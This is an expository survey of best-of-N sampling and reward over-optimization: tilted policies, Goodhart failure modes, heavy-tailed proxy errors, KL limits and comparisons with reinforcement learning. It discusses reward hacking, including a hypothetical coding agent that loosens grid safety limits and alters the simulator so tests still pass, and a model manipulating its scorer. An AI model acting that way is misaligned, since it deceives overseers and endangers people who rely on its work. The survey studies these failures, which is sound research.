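The temperature λ plays the same role as β. As λ approaches zero, the method always selects the highest-scoring candidate, which is ordinary best-of-N. As λ grows without limit, all candidates become equally likely and the output returns to the reference policy. If λ stays fixed while N grows, the output approaches the tilted optimum with β = λ. *Q-Probe* (2024) had also proved this limit for its own selection rule. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes how these policies turn into one another as N and λ change. If N goes to infinity and λ to zero, only the highest-scoring answers remain.

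For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence of the tilted optimum from soft best-of-N is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N, and that the 1/N rate can't be improved in general. With λ = 0.5 and N = 16, the bound is 0.09 nats. With λ = 0.1, N must be about 55,000 to bring the bound down to 0.1 nats. So the limiting policy can be a poor approximation of soft best-of-N when N is modest. In the outlier example, soft best-of-16 with λ = 10 returns the adversarial sentence at most 16 times in a million, although the limiting policy returns it almost every time.

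### Why the number of draws grows exponentially

Choosing among N independent draws makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the KL divergence from the base model can't exceed ln N. A divergence of D nats therefore takes at least e^D draws, and each further nat multiplies the minimum number of draws by about 2.7.

A formula in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) implies that redrawing until an answer passes a test takes e^D draws on average, which is exactly this minimum. Rejection sampling from a general tilted policy takes at least as many, because the number of draws depends on the largest multiplier, while the divergence depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. It can take many more. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the ratio of the two densities often grows exponentially with the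 dimension of the data, which makes acceptance very rare.

The same exponential appears in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by drawing from another and weighting the draws. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that roughly e^D draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate if the logarithms of the weights cluster around their mean. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate goes from inaccurate to accurate fairly suddenly around e^D. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses this threshold in work on rare events. Soft best-of-N picks from draws weighted in the same way, so it needs a similar number.

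For language models, the exponential growth in the number of draws soon becomes impractical. Matching the 14 and 18 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' two final reinforcement learning policies by selection would take at least 1.2 million and 66 million draws for every reply. Training does the extra computation in advance, after which each reply needs only one draw. *S³* (2026) makes a similar point about diffusion language models, which write text by refining a whole passage over many steps. The gains from filtering their finished outputs grow only logarithmically with the number of samples, so the paper recommends intervening during generation.

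### Selecting one step at a time

The exponential minimum applies to selecting among complete answers. A program that selects after each step can move much further from the original policy with the same amount of computation.

If a sequence of 100 fair coin flips is scored by its share of heads, a program that makes four attempts at each flip and keeps heads whenever it appears will average about 94 heads, using 400 flips. A program that generates complete sequences would need around 10^21 of them to expect one with 94 heads or more. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves the general result for rewards that add up over independent symbols: for a fixed improvement in average reward per symbol, the number of complete sequences needed grows exponentially with length, but the number of draws needed per symbol does not.

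Text is harder because the value of a step depends on what follows. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, each with probability one half. The safe opening always leads to a final score of 60, and the risky one leads to 100 or 0 with equal probability. Best-of-4 on complete answers returns a score of 100 in 68% of cases. Suppose the program instead selects the best of four openings by predicted average score, and then the best of four continuations. The safe opening's average of 60 beats the risky one's 50, so the program selects the risky opening only if all four candidates have it, and it returns a score of 100 in just 6% of cases. The induced policy now depends on where the program makes its selections and how it scores unfinished work, as well as on how final answers rank.

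For the tilted optimum, the value of a partial answer should be the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might complete it. With β = 10, that average is about 400 for the safe opening and 11,000 for the risky one, so a program that picks openings in proportion to these values would take the risky one 96% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling every step in proportion to the reference probability times this value gives exactly π*. This can also take exponentially less computation than rejecting complete answers, because even if the multiplier at each step is at most 2, the multiplier for a whole answer of H steps can reach 2^H.

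However, computing the ideal values is generally intractable, as *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also notes. Programs use learned estimates instead, and their errors can accumulate. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a model picks each token at random from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target is to avoid *c*. If an estimate overvalues partial answers ending in *a* by 10%, the program will choose *a* 52.4% of the time rather than 50%. The difference would be hard to notice in a short answer, but over 10,000 tokens the program would write about 5,240 *a*'s where the target policy would write 5,000, give or take 50, and the two policies would have almost no answers in common.

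The VGB method addresses this by letting the program backtrack. It treats all partial answers as a tree and takes a random walk on it, sometimes adding a step and sometimes deleting the last one. The probabilities of these moves are set so that, in the long run, the walk visits complete answers in proportion to π*, even if the estimates for partial answers are inaccurate. In tests that included generating balanced brackets and writing test cases for Python programs, VGB reproduced the target distribution better than simpler sampling methods.

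Other recent methods develop several partial answers at once. Sequential Monte Carlo extends each one by a step, weights it by its estimated promise, and then resamples, duplicating strong candidates and dropping weak ones. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) does this in blocks without additional training, estimating the value of looking ahead as it goes. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) applies soft best-of-N to one reasoning step at a time. Both use a limited number of candidates to approximate a reward-tilted distribution.

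Stepwise selection also loosens the limit on how much more likely an answer can become. Choosing the best of 16 candidates for each of ten blocks takes about as many tokens as generating 16 complete answers, but it can multiply an answer's probability by up to 16 at each block, or by about a trillion (16^10) overall. A one-in-a-billion harmful answer stays rare under ordinary best-of-16, which can raise its probability at most 16-fold, but stepwise selection could make it common if a scoring error favors each successive piece of it.

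## How selection on an imperfect score fails, and how much harm it can do

An answer can win a best-of-N selection because it is good or because its score is too high. Suppose all of a model's answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores half of them one point too high and the other half one point too low. Best-of-4 returns an underrated answer only if all four candidates are underrated, so the user gets an overrated one 15 times out of 16.

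*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) calls this the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. A developer who tested this reward model on a random sample of answers would find errors that average zero. The bias appears only among the selected answers, and it grows with N. To learn how good those answers are, the developer would have to score them again with a second measure whose errors are independent of the reward model's.

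The selected answer can still be better than an ordinary one even if its score overstates its quality. Whether selection helps or harms depends on where the scoring errors come from and how large they can get.

### Four ways a proxy fails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Marilyn Strathern later popularized a broader version, now known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures, which often occur together.

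Regressional Goodhart is the effect behind the winner's curse. Selecting for any inexact measure also selects for its errors, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, this seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for each score. But if the errors are equally large for all candidates, discounting shrinks every score in the same proportion, so the same candidate still wins.

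In extremal Goodhart, the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds at extreme scores. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, so the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is a rambling answer, far longer than anything in the training data, and it outscores everything else. Best-of-4 returns a rambling answer 0.4% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

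Causal Goodhart involves a correlation that doesn't reflect cause and effect. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Best-of-N then favors long candidates, including those that are long only through repetition. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for cases where someone intervenes in the system, so it is disputed whether selection alone can produce it.

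Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different goals. For example, if a system answers shopping questions by searching the web, a seller might discover which phrases its reward model overrates and add them to product pages. Few candidate answers quote those pages, but the ones that do tend to be selected. A capable model could also manipulate the scorer itself, though Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for this.

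### Errors that follow a bell curve

In a simple regressional case, an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-1,000 raises the average score by 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

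Gao and colleagues show that the gain divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances:

true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The variances are equal here, so half the gain in score is real. At N = 1,000, the returned answers are about 2.3 standard deviations better than average and overrated by the same amount. Selecting on a perfect score would produce that improvement with about 55 draws. The true gain still rises with N, from 1.2 standard deviations at N = 16 to 3.4 at N = 1,000,000.

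Selecting on a much noisier score still helps. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of quality, only a tenth of the gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality, but best-of-1,000 still improves quality by 1.0 standard deviations, about as much as best-of-4 with a perfect score.

This can hold even when errors are correlated with quality. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if the two jointly follow a bell curve, true quality keeps rising with the selection threshold as long as quality varies more than the errors do. They call this "benign" Goodhart because quality keeps improving even as the correlation between score and quality among the selected answers falls toward zero.

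In such a model, average quality is a straight-line function of the score, so increasing N either always helps or always hurts. The rise and later fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured in experiments must have another cause.

### Errors with heavy tails

One possible cause is occasional enormous errors in the score. Suppose that half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and that good answers deserve two points more than bad ones. The table compares two kinds of error. The first follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The second follows a power law. It is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x², so one answer in 100 has an error above 10 and one in 10,000 has an error above 100.

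| N | Good answers returned, bell-curve errors | Good answers returned, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 91% | 83% |
| 16 | 98% | 76% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 51% |

With power-law errors, increasing N improves the results up to about N = 5. Beyond that, the results get worse, and by N = 10,000 the benefit of selection is almost gone.

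A bad answer needs an error two points larger than a good answer does to reach the same score. If errors follow the bell curve, a good answer reaches a score of 4 with an error of 3, while a bad one needs an error of 5, which is about 3,000 times less likely. If they follow the power law, the winning score at large N might be 100, which requires an error of 99 from a good answer and 101 from a bad one. Those errors are almost equally likely, so you can tell almost nothing from the score about which kind of answer won.

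Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They model selection as keeping only answers that score above a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are independent of quality, heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than this, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than quality, the average quality of the selected answers returns to its level without selection. If the tail of the errors shrinks faster than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

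*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post on the same work, explains the difference by looking at how very high scores arise. With bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from a moderately large quality plus a moderately large error. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from one huge value, which will nearly always be an error if errors have the heavier tail.

One reader objected to the word "catastrophic," since an outcome no better than not selecting only leaves the developer where they started. The reply was that the word came from "catastrophic forgetting," a machine learning term for a model losing a skill it had learned. A second point in the reply was that independence rules out anything worse, so selecting on a flawed score can waste effort but can't make answers worse than the model's ordinary ones.

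#### When errors depend on quality

Other readers doubted that errors are independent of quality, and the authors agree that this assumption seems to fail in practice. Without it, thin tails are not enough to make strong selection safe. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exactly right for very good and very bad answers, but have bell-curve errors for answers within one standard deviation of the average. At high thresholds, nearly all the selected answers are middling ones with large errors, because a large error is much less rare than an equally large quality. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average quality as 0, but it should be 1, because the middling answers that reach the highest scores are mostly those near the top of their range. With either limit, average quality stops improving as the threshold rises,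 whereas it would have grown without limit if the best answers' scores had been as noisy as the middling ones'.

Selection can also produce answers far worse than a random draw. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, quality is never negative and averages 1, and the worst answers tend to have the largest errors. In the simplest version, the average quality of answers that score above m falls roughly as 1/m. The answers with the top 1% of scores then have an average quality of about 0.01.

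Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it can fail if average quality rises and falls several times as the score increases. For example, suppose that answers ranked by score are good in the bottom half, bad from there to the 99th percentile, good from there to the 99.99th, and bad above that. Best-of-N returns a good answer 51% of the time at N = 1, 8% at N = 5, 92% at N = 300, and almost never at N = 100,000. Tests at a few values of N therefore don't establish what happens at larger ones.

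#### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model scores that roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched automatically for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text, but the chat model would generate it with a probability of about e^−1340, so no feasible number of draws would produce it.

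These results suggest that the errors are thin-tailed but don't prove it, because the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors. If the errors are thin-tailed, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured probably come from dependence between error and quality, as Kwa and colleagues suggest. That would fit Gao and colleagues' view that extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible.

### A limit on rare outcomes

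Because best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, it can do only limited harm if harmful answers are rare to begin with, however bad the score is. If a single draw from the reference policy is harmful with probability p, then

P(harmful answer under best-of-N) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ N·p.

An outcome with a reference probability of one in a million therefore has a probability of at most 0.1% under best-of-1,000. By the same reasoning, when harms differ in size, the average harm per reply is at most N times the reference policy's average, on any scale that starts at zero. Both limits hold regardless of which answers are harmful and whether the reward model favors them.

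Jessica Taylor's proposal for safer AI relies on a guarantee of this kind. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the problem using an AI system told to make money on the stock market. If its objective counts only money, the system isn't penalized for accidentally causing a crash. Taylor's paper, presented at a 2016 workshop, proposes replacing such a maximizer with a quantilizer, which ranks the actions of a trusted source, such as human traders, and picks at random from the top share q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If the traders cause a crash once in 10 million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 causes one at most once in 10,000.

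Best-of-1,000 has the same cap as that quantilizer, a factor of 1,000, but its pick falls outside the top 0.1% of answers 37% of the time, while the quantilizer always picks from within it. For language models, the quantilizer has the same output distribution as rewind-and-repeat, which redraws until an answer reaches a chosen score.

Both guarantees depend on the reference policy already being safe enough. If a model's ordinary answers do serious harm 1% of the time, the bound for best-of-100 is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Ruling out rare harms also takes a lot of testing. A tester who finds no harmful answer in three million independent draws can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful answers is below about one in a million. The bound applies to each selection separately, so it weakens quickly when a program selects at every step of a long answer.

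### What a KL budget permits

A limit on KL divergence looks like a similar safeguard, but it is much weaker against rare outcomes. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.91 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could concentrate on one outcome and otherwise answer just as the reference policy does. If that outcome has reference probability p and the new policy raises it to a, the divergence is

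a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)].

Setting this equal to 5.91 and solving for a gives the highest probability that the budget allows.

| Reference probability | Highest possible under best-of-1,000 | Highest possible for any policy at 5.91 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 32% |

Making an outcome a thousand times rarer lowers its maximum probability under best-of-N by about the same factor, but under the KL budget it lowers the maximum only from 48% to 32%. This is because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome becomes. Making an outcome a million times as likely adds only 13.8 nats, multiplied by the share of replies in which it occurs. Even a budget of one nat, roughly the divergence of best-of-6, would allow a one-in-a-million outcome to occur in almost 10% of replies.

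Kwa and colleagues proved that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original policy. In the earlier example with power-law errors, an error above 10,000 occurs about once in 100 million answers. A policy that raises this rate to once in 1,000 increases its average score by about 20 points while diverging by only about 0.01 nats, even if its answers are no better.

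This shows what a KL budget permits, but not which policy reinforcement learning will produce. Kwa and colleagues point out that the result depends on how training unfolds, and that policies of this kind are only one family among those that score well. Gao and colleagues warn that very small but well-targeted changes to a policy could substantially alter its behavior within a small KL budget. Two policies can therefore have the same KL divergence of 5.91 nats but very different worst cases.

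Chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure. It depends on the square of how much more likely each answer has become, so large increases count heavily. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw showing that a limit on chi-squared divergence also limits the gap between proxy and true reward, if the two are sufficiently correlated under the reference policy. A policy with the same chi-squared divergence as best-of-1,000 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most 2.2%. That is far below 48%, but still 22 times the maximum under best-of-1,000 itself.

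### Catastrophe from exact maximization

The most pessimistic results concern systems that optimize without such limits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is fixed in advance and "consequentialist," meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

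In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when sensor readings get too high, so the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to cause one, because it would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

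The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, such as an untrained network's policy. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless. The second is the value of competently maximizing an arbitrary reward unrelated to what people want, which the researchers expect to be much worse.

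Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information needed ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, the first with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold and the second with a probability slightly above the worse baseline. D roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/a the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. If the first probability is 0.5, the second is 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the proxy would need at least 2.3 billion bits. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that identifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that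 millions or billions of outcomes might be needed.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Human preferences clearly don't work that way. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but it still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about another. The size of the bound depends heavily on this assumption, and the researchers leave a fuller treatment to future work.

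Best-of-N with a modest N doesn't meet the conditions of these theorems. Their agent finds the policy with the highest proxy reward no matter how unusual it is, while best-of-N only compares N answers sampled from the reference policy. If the highest-scoring plan is catastrophic and the reference policy generates it once in a billion draws, the exact maximizer chooses it every time, while best-of-100 chooses it at most once in 10 million replies on average. The theorems' consequentialist premise also fits less well when a reward model scores the answer itself rather than the consequences of acting on it. It fits better when a system scores agents by results, such as passing tests or earning money.

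Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimization can be useful. They replace exact maximization with a tilted policy that stays close to the best uninformed policies. Under a mild condition, for any limit on the proxy's information, there is a proxy and an amount of optimization pressure that together do better than the uninformed policies. The theorem doesn't specify how much pressure to use, so it can't justify any particular N.

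An uninformed policy is a safe starting point because it lacks the competence to do much damage. This safety does not carry over to today's language models, which have been trained on an enormous amount of information about the world. Their rare answers may include competent and harmful plans, so the N·p bound is only as reassuring as the evidence that p is small.

Marklund and colleagues leave open whether systems with frozen weights are safe, noting that they don't explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective once deployed. But if a developer adds best-of-N and scores candidates by their results, the combined system does explicitly optimize one, even though the weights stay frozen.

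## What happens when best-of-N and reinforcement learning optimize the same reward

Comparing best-of-N fairly with reinforcement learning requires the same starting model, the same proxy reward and a trusted measure of the true reward. *WebGPT* met these conditions in 2021 but relied on human judges, who are too expensive to consult at hundreds of settings. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of human judges, so they could optimize with both methods well past the point where the answers stopped improving.

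### The 2022 experiment

Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the researchers labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 such comparisons, then optimized the policy against each proxy. They ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

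With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the average gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, best-of-N returned "A sponge." With N = 100, it returned a description of a tornado, which scored 0.66 higher on the proxy and 0.82 lower on the gold model. With N = 30,000, it returned a description of a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Gao and colleagues caution that single prompts don't follow the average trend. The gold model is also only another reward model and can disagree with people, most of whom would prefer the sponge to the pothole.

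Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold scores for each method, measuring distance from the original policy by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

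α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Each method has its own α and β. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so their gold scores peak later and higher. The last two rows follow from the formulas. For instance, if the gold score peaked at best-of-30, it would return to its starting level at about best-of-46,000.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

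Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the same reinforcement learning curve to results from direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, all of which train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure of quality. Quality again rose and then fell. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-N shape, fitted about equally well. The two formulas may therefore be weak evidence of any basic difference between selecting answers and training on them.

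### Equal divergence or equal proxy score

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given gain in gold score, and also a much larger one before the gold score began to fall. One reason is that the divergence of best-of-N grows only as ln N. PPO starts each step from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

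Some of that movement may also be unrelated to the reward. Suppose the original model begins half its answers with "Sure," and training happens to make it begin all of them that way. If the opening affects neither score, the change adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of movement with no benefit. Ten such independent habits would add 6.9 nats, which is more than the total for best-of-1,000. Best-of-N doesn't change how common a feature is if the feature is unrelated to the score.

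A small divergence doesn't guarantee less exploitation, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely and equally worthless answers, where the proxy wrongly awards one point to the second. Raising the second answer's probability to 40% at the expense of the third exploits this error more than the original policy did, even though the divergence is only 0.013 nats. A policy that gives the first answer 70% of the time and each of the others 15% exploits the error less than the original, with a divergence of 0.280 nats.

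Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking optimization within one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-N's gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N did.

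That higher peak comes from one experimental setup with mostly default PPO settings, and the order can be reversed. In another of Wahi's examples, with five possible answers, the proxy gives its highest scores to two rare, poor answers. Best-of-N raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 at N = 8, while the tilted optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning reaches at most 0.67. With a second proxy, which overrates the most common answer, both methods make the answers worse from the start.

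Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is weak evidence that over-optimization depends more on the proxy than on the policy, since they tested only two policy sizes.

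All these curves show the gap between two reward models, the proxy and the gold model. The experiment doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxies also come from the same GPT-3 family as the gold model, so they may share errors that gold scores can't detect. Each trial was a single reply to a single prompt, by a model far smaller than current ones.

### How much the preference data can support

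In the 2022 experiment, proxies trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. But Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

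They derive this law from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The original policy picks among suitable answers without regard to reward. Then, for any policy,

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof establishes two separate limits. The first comes from the divergence. The reward of the chosen answer follows the bell curve under the original policy, and no policy within K nats of that policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from the bell curve, which is where the logarithm in the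 second limit comes from.

To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues rank a set of about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer its budget allows. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

The data limit rises very slowly with pM. Increasing pM from one thousand to one million raises the maximum gain from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. In this model, there is no benefit to increasing the KL divergence beyond about ln(pM). Best-of-N has a divergence close to ln N − 1, so N should grow no faster than in proportion to M.

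The upper limit applies to trained policies as well as selected ones, because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced. It does assume that rewards are independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize to answers they have never seen, sometimes well and sometimes badly. The theorem also predicts that the expected true reward will level off rather than fall, because its proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured require a worse proxy.

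Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, the researchers found the N that gave the highest average gold score and recorded the gain at that peak. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M itself 57%. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better than log M by a statistically significant margin, but when noise flipped a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The experiments therefore support the logarithm well but provide weaker evidence for the square root.

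The law held equally well when exponential tilting replaced best-of-N. But the tilting only reweighted the same 8,192 answers, without training a policy, so the result concerns the distribution that reinforcement learning aims for, which PPO may not reach. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

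In similar experiments, Khalaf and colleagues found that best-of-N led to worse reward hacking when the proxy was trained on less data or noisier labels. In some runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat up to moderate values of N and then suddenly rose.

### Tests that wrong programs pass

When unit tests replace the learned proxy, some wrong programs pass if the tests are incomplete. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used each collection's original tests to select programs and a much more extensive set to check whether those programs were correct.

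Weaker models had a lower maximum accuracy because a smaller share of their passing programs was correct. Even with unlimited draws, some of them would be less accurate than GPT-4o, then a leading model, was with a single draw.

Extra draws can also do harm before the limit is reached, because easy tasks pass early and the later draws go mostly to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It finds 58% of the tasks easy and writes a correct program for them 87% of the time. On the other 42% it is right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results:

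| Draws allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The third draw adds 2.8 points of correct programs and 3.9 points of wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two draws, even if computation is free. If it does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't use this model at all. In the actual test data, when a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues highlight. When the assumed harm was lower, the best number was much higher for some model families than for others. The wrong programs that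 passed were also less readable than the correct ones.

Iyengar repeated part of this work in 2026 and found that better models' mistakes are harder to catch. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a better model makes fewer mistakes. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

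Choosing the highest-scoring answer rather than any answer that passes can raise or lower the limit on accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer with the highest combined score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection by a single judge's verdict. Adding judges didn't help on the mathematics problems, because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

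### Results on coding agents

Much recent work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix by editing a code repository. Best-of-N treats each attempt as one long answer, even though it can involve many steps. In *SWE-World* (2026), selecting the best of eight attempts with a specially trained scorer raised an agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two other scorers reached only about 59% on the same attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 61.4% on a single attempt for a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning, and substantial further gains from selecting among its attempts. These results show that selection can still help after reinforcement learning, but not which method is better, since the agents and rewards differ.

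The closest comparison on this benchmark is in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which tests two scorers on the same agent task. They were almost equally good for best-of-N, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards for reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, but the second made training unstable until it collapsed.

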